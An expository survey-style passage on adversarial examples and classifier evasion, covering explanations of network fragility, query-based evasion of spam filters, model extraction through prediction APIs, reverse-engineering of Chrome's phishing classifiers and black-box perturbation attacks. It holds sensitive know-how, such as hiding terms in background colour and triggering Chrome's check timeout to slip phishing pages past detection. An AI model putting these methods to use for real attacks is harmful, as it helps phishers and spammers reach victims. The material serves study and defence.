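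Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to fool the network as it learns. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in this network's last hidden layer, then gave the altered image the training image's label. An ordinary network trained on the altered images classified 85.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 21.85% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 0% and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

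This second result is less certain than the first. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. With a smaller budget of 3/255, robust accuracy rose to 42.2%, so changing the data does help against weak attacks. But a network trained normally on the "robust" images still seems to find brittle patterns in them.

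### Leakage, distillation and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in 2019, Goh suspected that PGD had added faint traces of robust features to the randomly relabelled images. Random labels are unrelated to an image's visible content, so even a slight change towards "dog" makes dog-like shapes a little more common under that label. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features and got 23.5% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. He compared this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure, since the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Leakage could therefore account for more of the result than his comparison suggests. When the labels followed the fixed rule, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% total for those labels is much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% for random labels.

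Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the clean test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which labels produced by a trained network carry information about what that network learned. He also labelled pictures of clothing with a digit classifier's predictions, and a new network trained on them recognised 91% of real digits.

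Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because a new network could not become accurate by copying features that were useless on ordinary images. Their answer is fair, but the best evidence for it came from another critic.

Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, kept giving the right answer. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but caused the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD perturbations, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. Training on his perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD in the same set-up. The labels matched the first network's predictions in both cases,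 so matching a model's predictions isn't enough for a new network to learn the true classes, and the content of the perturbations also matters.

Nakkiran's result also means that some adversarial examples are what he calls bugs, quirks of one trained network with no counterpart in the data. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They claimed that fixing bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use brittle features.

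Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks exploit bugs in a single network rather than patterns that other networks also use. They attacked one network and compared how four others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, responded to the original and altered images. They divided the change in those four networks' output by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network, and a value near 1 suggests that the attack changed a pattern all the networks use. With a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. At the usual budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did. By this measure, bugs matter for very small perturbations but hardly at all at 8/255. The measure assumes that a pattern shared by several networks comes from the data, but it could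 also come from their common architecture.

A training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small weight changes gave further evidence of two weaknesses. It cut the share of apparent bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average L∞ change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these patterns should be called useful. They built image sets that kept only robust or only non-robust features and gave them to methods that learn without labels, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. They then trained a simple classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307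 for non-robust ones. On a second, harder set of photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels but 0.074 with a method that learns to match altered copies of the same image.

So non-robust features are shortcuts for predicting labels and a poor basis for learning about images in general. This helps explain why people don't use them, but it doesn't weaken the original explanation, which is about networks trained to predict labels.

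### Theorems about unavoidable errors

Other researchers have proved that, for some kinds of data, every classifier that makes a few mistakes must be easy to fool. Gilmer and colleagues studied points spread evenly over two concentric spheres, where the classifier must identify which sphere a point came from. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers more than a tiny part of the surface, so if a classifier gets such a region wrong, a small change can move almost any point into it.

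A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a classifier's inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in that many dimensions and it gets 1% of the surface wrong, the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.042 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. A training method can increase the typical distance beyond 0.042 only by reducing the error rate.

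The proof applies only to data spread evenly across all those dimensions, and photographs aren't. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the same calculation puts a typical point about 0.5 from the errors, more than ten times as far as in the high-dimensional case. An attacker can also change every pixel of a real image independently, without having to produce another natural photograph, and the sphere calculation doesn't cover such changes.

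Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result for images in the full cube of possible pixel values. They assume that no class has its probability concentrated too densely in a small part of the cube, and their guarantee weakens as the concentration increases. Natural images fill a tiny part of the cube, since almost any random choice of pixels looks like static, so the guarantee may be very weak for them. Ilyas and colleagues object that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard images. Any hard limit on robustness is therefore above what those classifiers achieve.

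Tsipras and colleagues described a case in which making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. Suppose one feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Another 400 features each have a mean of 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the class 99.997% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.4 can reverse the sign of all 400 means, and a classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.997% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is still right 95% of the time under attack, but on clean data it is almost five percentage points less accurate than one that uses the average.

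This trade-off exists only if the robust feature is sometimes wrong and only the fragile features can correct its errors. Nobody knows whether the first condition holds for photographs in the long run. People can usually tell a clear picture of a cat from one of a dog without using faint patterns, which suggests that robust features could be nearly sufficient. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds a fragile one. A measured drop in accuracy after adversarial training (the defences section gives figures) may therefore reflect the training method and the amount of data available rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

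Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke relates a model's sensitivity to small input changes to its number of parameters. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants. Where this rate is high, a small change to the input can have a large effect on the output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the bound is about 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at about 150 million parameters. A model may therefore need far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit them at all.

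The theorem assumes that some labels are unpredictable, that the inputs spread out roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere, and that the weights stay within reasonable limits. To test noisy labels, Nakkiran gave 10% of his black and white squares the wrong label and trained a network on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image, although classifying by the simple average withstands changes of nearly 0.9. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

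Real photographs probably meet the assumption about spread only within the few dimensions along which they vary. If we use 20 dimensions instead of 3,072, the bound reaches 1 at about a million parameters. Many networks larger than that are still fragile, so size may be necessary for robustness but can't be sufficient.

### How much of image space does a network call "cat"?

Salvatore and colleagues study the regions of input space that the network assigns to each class, rather than the data. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from the manifold for "cat", for example, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9.

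They measure the dimension of these samples with the participation ratio. It takes the variance λ of the samples along each of their principal directions and computes

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, with variances 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 64/32, or 2. Variances of 4, 1 and 0 give about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction. Equal variation in all 3,072 directions gives 3,072.

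The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. The samples look like static to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results even when the text was a string of random letters.

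The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a region with so many dimensions passes close to everything. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid is completely flat, and each adds 1/6 on average. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the distance left over if the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough in its own directions. In their simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

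That is a big drop, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only about a tenth of that on average. The toy formula shows why high-dimensional regions are closer, but the distances it predicts are still too large to account for real attacks.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and random images were farther from those regions. A few samples from the lowest-dimensional regions looked like horses, dogs or deer.

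This is a correlation, and the way they measured it could produce some of it. Random noise varies equally in every pixel, so it has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a slight change is enough to make a network call noise a "cat", the samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio has to be close to 3,072. A high dimension would then be a sign of the network's fragility rather than the reason for it. The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also much harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give real images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

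The relationship isn't close either. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its "frog" region had a participation ratio of 3,016, nearly the same as in a network with no robustness at all. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink its regions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dimension from the effects of other changes made by robust training. A causal test would lower the dimension directly and then attack the network.

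### Features that share directions

A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but the network may have thousands of features to store. According to the superposition account, the network can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, provided that few are active at once. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer can point 120 degrees apart. Increasing one by 1 then changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5, which is called interference.

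An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05. Changing each by 0.02 in the right direction raises the reading for "cat" by 1.0 without adding anything cat-like. Changing the "cat" feature itself by 0.02 would raise it by only 0.02. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but the overlaps give a reason why a score depends on so many small contributions.

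*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, found that in small artificial networks, vulnerability rose in step with the number of features stored per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the problem in real networks this explains. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that making the networks more robust through adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they report only the adversarial training experiment. It shows that adversarial training affects superposition, but superposition could be a side effect, just as dimension could be in the 18 networks.

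*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), by Stevinson and colleagues, also attributes adversarial vulnerability to interference. It combines toy models with experiments on public datasets. The case is strongest in toy models, where researchers choose the features and can count them, whereas in a real network they first have to decide what the features are.

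### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network could learn brittle but predictive patterns, store them in overlapping directions, and respond to them almost linearly. Its "cat" region would then probably reach close to most images. The limit theorems could also hold, because they describe what no classifier can do on certain data, while the other explanations describe what trained networks do. The explanations conflict only if one is supposed to account for every adversarial example. The relabelling experiment with the fixed rule shows that not all adversarial examples come from overfitting, and Nakkiran's perturbations show that not all come from useful features.

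Other predictions could help distinguish the accounts. If each network packed its features together in its own arbitrary way, attacks that exploit interference should mostly fail on a network trained from different starting weights. But at a perturbation budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues found almost no attacks that were specific to one network. Superposition can still explain most attacks at that budget if different networks tend to overlap the same features, perhaps because the data make certain arrangements more likely. Researchers could check this by comparing which features overlap in each network.

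A more decisive experiment would reduce superposition in an ordinary image classifier without training it on perturbed images. The network should become much harder to fool if interference is the main cause, but if non-robust features are, it should stay fragile as long as those patterns help it predict the labels. Measuring the dimension of the perceptual manifolds before and after would also test Salvatore and colleagues' prediction that robustness can't improve unless that dimension falls.

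## How does an attacker find out which features a hidden classifier relies on?

The researchers in the last section could inspect the networks they studied, but a spammer usually sees only which messages get through someone else's filter, and has to infer from that which words matter. How hard this is depends mostly on what the attacker can see, which may be only the classifier's verdict, a score as well, or the whole model if it runs on the attacker's own computer.

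### Learning just enough about a filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) defined the problem of learning just enough about a classifier to evade it. A year earlier, Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the spam filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker knows the features but not the weights, starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can submit any other message to see the verdict. Each change to the spammer's ideal message makes it less useful, because a message that no longer names the product sells less of it. The attacker wants the most useful message that gets through, and must find it with a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

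Suppose a hidden filter has two features, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and blocks a message if 2a + b − 1.5 is above zero. It blocks (1, 1) and allows (0, 0), and by searching the line between them the attacker finds that the boundary passes through (0.5, 0.5). The attacker then raises a by 0.1. The filter blocks (0.6, 0.5) but allows (0.6, 0), so at a = 0.6 the boundary lies between b = 0 and b = 0.5. The attacker tries the midpoint, 0.25, which the filter allows, then 0.375, which it blocks, and keeps halving the interval. After nine of these queries, the interval is less than 0.001 wide, around b = 0.3. Lowering b by 0.2 therefore cancels raising a by 0.1, so a weighs twice as much as b.

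The attacker can't learn the scale of the weights from the verdicts, since a filter that used 20a + 10b − 15 would give the same answers. But the attacker doesn't need the scale. If the ideal message is (0.6, 0.8), lowering a by 0.25 gets it through, and so does lowering b by 0.5. The attacker should change a if both features are equally hard to change per unit, but b if a is three times as hard.

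Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features works in much the same way. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match those of the allowed message, until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must have some weight, and the attacker measures the weights of the other features relative to it with searches like the one above. If the filter is linear and the costs of separate changes add up, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like with a polynomial number of queries.

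### When a word is either there or not

Most spam filters of the time recorded only whether each word was present, so an attacker couldn't change a feature in small steps, which made the weights much harder to learn. A word with a tiny weight changes the classification only if the other words bring the message's score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be as hard as the subset-sum problem (choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total). Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word can affect the classification is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every filter.

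The attacker can still find a message that gets through with few changes to the spam, without learning the weights. Lowd and Meek's method starts from the allowed message and treats it as the spam plus a list of changes. It undoes any change that isn't needed, then tries to replace two changes with one, and stops when neither step produces a message that gets through. Suppose the spam is 5 points over the threshold and the allowed message differs from it by three changes, which take off 3, 2 and 1 points. The attacker can't see these points, but finds that the message still gets through without the one-point change. If adding another word takes off 6 points, that change can replace the remaining two.

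When every change counts equally, the final message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible message. If a message could fool the classifier with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would outweigh two of the current ones, and the method would have found that swap.

To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could add or remove only words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, 1,000 common words, or 1,000 random words. The table gives medians over 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list, leaving out runs that failed at the start.

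| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the cheapest message | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

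Even the worst runs needed only 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well below the guaranteed limit of 2. However, the method failed to start in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the classification. The query counts are also high for a real spammer, since each query is an email to a test account, and an email provider could notice thousands of near-identical messages. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of email would considerably reduce the number of queries.

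### Evasion without the weights

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can often also evade a classifier with continuous features without learning its weights. Their result applies to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. These classifiers include linear filters and detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag the rest as abnormal.

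If the set of blocked messages is convex, an attacker can rule out many messages with a few queries. Suppose there are two features, and the attacker wants to keep the total change to them small. The messages with a total change of at most C form a diamond around the ideal message, and each corner of the diamond changes one feature by C. If the filter blocks all four corners, it also blocks everything between them, so evasion requires a total change greater than C. If it allows any corner, a total change of C is enough. The attacker then adjusts C and tries again.

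With 100 features, the diamond has 200 corners. If the attacker knows that the smallest change that evades the classifier is between 1 and 100 units, six rounds, or at most 1,200 queries, are enough to get within 10% of that minimum. The attacker then has one message that evades the classifier with a nearly minimal change, but knows very little about the rest of the boundary. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a general convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features, so evasion can be far easier than reverse engineering.

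Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values, and they acknowledge that this isn't always realistic. There may be no real email or program with the values the search needs. Their guarantee also doesn't extend to deep networks in general, whose regions may not be convex.

### Solving for the weights from a score

A classifier that returns its confidence gives away much more. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability p, and anyone can reverse that step:

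ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The attacker knows the left side from the answer and the x values from the query, so each query gives a linear equation in the d weights and the offset β. With d + 1 queries, none of them redundant, the attacker can solve for all the weights and the offset. If the two-feature filter above were a logistic regression, it would return 0.1824 for (0, 0), 0.6225 for (1, 0) and 0.3775 for (0, 1). The left sides are then −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the offset is −1.5 and the weights are 2 and 1. With three queries, the attacker recovers the whole model, including the scale, which they couldn't learn from the verdicts.

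Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to extract logistic regressions trained on various public datasets. Each extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an extraction would have cost less than ten cents. They also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service, as stand-ins for a victim's, and copied two of them with 650 and 1,485 queries.

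Neural networks took more work because their equations aren't linear, so Tramèr and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a copy to the returned probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Decision trees sort inputs through a series of questions, so they have no weights to solve for. The exact confidence value often identified which branch an input had reached, so the attacker could vary one feature at a time until the value changed, then infer the question from the change.

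Rounding the scores makes each equation less accurate. If the two-feature model rounds to two decimals, the same three queries give weights of about 2.01 and 1.03, and if it rounds to one decimal, they give 1.79 and 0.98. Rounding causes larger errors when the score is near 0 or 1. For example, 0.998 becomes 1.00, which makes the left side of the equation infinite. An attacker can get around this by searching for the input at which the rounded score changes from 0.18 to 0.19, where the true probability must be 0.185. This takes around ten queries per equation instead of one, but it makes the weights accurate again.

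If the owner hides the scores completely, the attacker sees only labels, as in Lowd and Meek's problem. Tramèr and colleagues could still use labels to build copies that agreed with the original models over 99% of the time, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. That is an obstacle if the owner charges for queries or limits them.

An email filter made by the security company Proofpoint leaked its scores in email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used collected scores to train a copy of the filter, a case known as Proof Pudding. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, Pearce and Landers studied the copy to learn what the filter scored favorably, then wrote malicious emails that got past the live system. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the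 flaw, covers versions up to 8 September 2019.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The leak helps an attacker write emails the filter will accept, but it doesn't give anyone control of a computer, and the attacker still has to persuade the recipient to do something.

### Extracting neural networks from labels alone

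More recent work on extraction uses methods from code-breaking to try to copy a classifier exactly rather than closely. Most of it targets networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The slope of the network's output changes at the inputs where a unit switches on or off, which gives the attacker information about that unit's weights. Early attacks of this kind needed the raw scores.

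In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first attack that can, in theory, produce an exact functional copy of a network from its labels alone. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then argued that the work needed grows only polynomially with the network's size.

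*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that the polynomial result can't hold for every deep network. Some units are on for almost every input, so the attacker almost never sees them switch. Even one such unit can stop the attack until the attacker recovers that unit's weights, and ignoring it makes the copy inaccurate. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so the difficulty of the attack depends on depth as well as the number of parameters.

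*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deal with attackers who see only labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the requirement that the attacker know the network's architecture in advance.

Image classifiers can have millions of parameters, so copying a large deployed model exactly is much harder than copying the 100,000-parameter network in these experiments. To evade a classifier, however, an attacker can use even a rough copy as a surrogate.

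### Classifiers that run on the attacker's computer

A classifier built into a web browser or an antivirus program is on every user's computer, including the attacker's. The attacker can make unlimited queries without anyone noticing, and can also take the program apart. (Researchers did this to Cylance's malware detector, a case that belongs with attacks on programs.)

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reverse-engineered the filter that Google's Chrome browser used to detect phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They found the scoring function by running Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, in a debugger and comparing what it did on a phishing page and on a legitimate one. The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Each rule had a weight and almost always contained one to four features, such as a word on the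 page or part of its web address. A page that scored 0.5 or more counted as phishing.

The weights were readable in the computer's memory, but Google had disguised the features with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a code nobody can feasibly reverse. An attacker can still guess a text, apply the same function and check whether the codes match. Liang and colleagues did this with lists of domain names, known phishing addresses and large collections of text in seven languages. Testing about 8,000 endings of web addresses, such as ".com", revealed 69 features in about five minutes. In total, they recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which fully revealed 1,807 rules (84.8%) and partly revealed another 196.

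They then tested the results on 100 recent phishing pages. In one experiment they added features that lower the score. Adding structural features, such as links or form elements, was enough to fool the classifier on every page, with 2.2 additions on average and six at most. In the other experiment they removed features that raise the score, and this also worked on every page, with at most five removals. Adding six terms to an imitation of the Chase Bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. An attacker can hide such terms from visitors by making them the same colour as the background.

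Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the rules with a deep network, arguing that nobody could then work out which parts of a page to change. Google later added a deep network that classifies a screenshot of the page, and kept the old kind of filter alongside it. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues, including Liang, tested the new classifier in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They copied the network out of the browser's memory and rebuilt it so that they could compute gradients. The gradients showed which pixels to change, so the team didn't need to understand the network's features.

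The harder part was turning the altered pixels back into a web page. The browser shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it, so Miao and colleagues had to find a full-size picture that would shrink to the image they wanted. They then laid this picture over the page while keeping its buttons and text boxes working. All 135 phishing pages in their test, which the classifier had caught before the changes, got past it afterwards. Chrome doesn't check pages hosted on a local machine, so they ran the test in a copy of Chromium modified to check them.

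Miao and colleagues also found that Liang's method still worked on the old filter, even though Google had changed its model several times. This partly answers Lowd and Meek's open question of whether knowledge about a filter would be of any use after retraining.

Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, followed Chrome's phishing protection from 2019 to 2023 and found that many phishing pages got through without their makers having to study the classifier. In May 2020, they visited 300 known phishing sites, and 34% never reached the classifier. One reason was that Chrome stops the check if extracting a page's features takes more than half a second. An attacker can trigger this timeout by filling the page with a huge number of elements, without knowing any of the classifier's weights.

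The filter based on page content also missed most of the phishing pages it did score. Pourmohamad and colleagues report a detection rate of 14%, but they attribute it to the May 2020 test in one place and to the latest model in another, so it is unclear how much the filter improved. Their sites came from a public list of phishing pages, and they didn't measure how many legitimate pages the filter flagged by mistake. The two earlier studies therefore reported perfect evasion rates against a filter that often missed ordinary phishing pages anyway.

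### Which features can the attacker use?

Liang and colleagues decided which features to remove from a page by taking one out, scoring the page again and comparing the scores, a method called occlusion. With an image, the attacker covers one patch at a time, usually with plain grey, and records how the score changes. Occlusion is one kind of attribution, a family of methods that divide responsibility for a decision among the features of the input. An attacker who has the model can also use the gradient, although it measures the effect of very small changes to a feature rather than the effect of removing it.

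These methods can mislead when the classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1. The six terms added to the Chase Bank imitation lowered the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by about 7.5, an average of 1.25 each. A drop of 1.25 lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.22, but it lowers a probability of 0.9986 only to 0.995, so the feature looks unimportant. An attacker who sees only a verdict, or a score rounded to two decimals, would see no change in the second case.

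Testing features one at a time also fails when one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains "password" or "verify". If a message contains both, removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so neither appears to matter. If a rule instead adds 3 points only when two features are both present, removing either one lowers the score by 3, so their contributions appear to add up to 6. In Chrome's filter, the same feature could also appear in one rule that raised the score and another that lowered it. Liang and colleagues therefore searched for sets of features to remove together, but a page with 20 features has more than a million possible sets.

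When an attacker covers part of an image with a grey square, the score can drop because the covered part mattered or because the square itself affected the result. The model may never have been trained on images with such squares.

Even a correct explanation of a decision may be no use to an attacker who can't change the features it identifies. Lowd and Meek point out that a sender can't directly change many of the features in a spam filter, and Nelson and colleagues allow for this by giving changes to such features an infinite penalty. An attacker should therefore rank features by how much they change the score relative to how hard they are to alter. A word with a modest weight that can be hidden in the background colour may be more useful than the strongest feature on the page. Miao and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they chose pixels, by subtracting how much each pixel would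 draw a viewer's eye from how much it contributed to the classifier's decision.

Attackers can sometimes hide a feature that seems essential to the attack. Phishing pages use login forms to collect passwords, but some now show the form only after the visitor scans a QR code or takes some other step. In April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues set up harmless imitations of both kinds of site, with the form shown immediately or only after such a step, and waited a week to see which ones Google would block without anyone reporting them. With Chrome's standard protection and randomly chosen web addresses, Google blocked 18 of the 35 sites that showed a login form immediately and none of the 35 that didn't. The two groups also differed in design, so the form may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that Chrome's protection relied heavily on a feature that an attacker could hide.

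## How does an attacker build a perturbation without the model's gradients?

Liang and colleagues could test the features of a phishing page one at a time, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. To fool an image classifier with changes too small to notice, an attacker usually has to change many of these values in roughly the right direction. The gradient gives that direction, but computing it requires access to the model. Attackers without the model estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores, explore the decision boundary using only labels, or use the gradient of a different model. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in their survey, *SoK*.

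### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can compute a loss f from them and measure how f responds to each pixel value. The usual formula takes a small step h in both directions:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. This is the finite-difference method, and it takes two queries per value. The three-pixel strip needs six queries and the photograph needs 301,056. At ten queries a second, one gradient would take more than eight hours, and ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) would need ten of them. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, brought this method to deep networks. It doesn't wait for the full gradient, but measures a few randomly chosen values, changes them, and moves on to others.

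Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead test directions that involve every pixel at once. The attacker generates n images of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, adds and subtracts a small amount σ of each, and computes

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

Each noise image is weighted by how much it raised the loss, so the sum points roughly along the gradient. This estimate takes 2n queries, where n is the number of noise images the attacker chooses to use.

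An attacker who knew the weights of the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels could shift its score by 1.0. With 100 noise images, or 200 queries, NES gets the sign of about 54% of the weights right, and a perturbation of the same size then shifts the score by about 0.08, compared with typically 0.01 for random noise. To flip the photograph that scored 0.6, the attacker needs about 80% of the signs, which takes around 14,000 queries, while measuring every pixel in both directions takes 20,000. So a random direction isn't much more informative than a single pixel. But NES lets the attacker act on a poor estimate, stop early if the photograph was close to the boundary, and measure again before the estimate goes out of date.

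Attackers save more queries by measuring fewer values. If they change the photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, there are 2,352 values instead of 150,528, and finite differences need 4,704 queries. But the best perturbation made of blocks is weaker than the best one overall.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation of each colour channel in it to +ε or −ε, and queries the classifier. It keeps the change only if the loss rises. The squares get smaller over time. The attacker learns from each query only whether one guess helped, but nearly every pixel is always at the edge of the budget, where the strongest L∞ perturbations tend to be. Suya and colleagues find that random search works best for a fixed budget, especially in L∞, while gradient estimates do better when the attacker wants the smallest possible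 change.

In *RobustBlack*, a comparison of black-box attacks, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024, since revised) gave Square Attack 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It fooled an undefended ImageNet network more than 40% of the time. They also summarise the attack's original results on ImageNet, where it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier methods.

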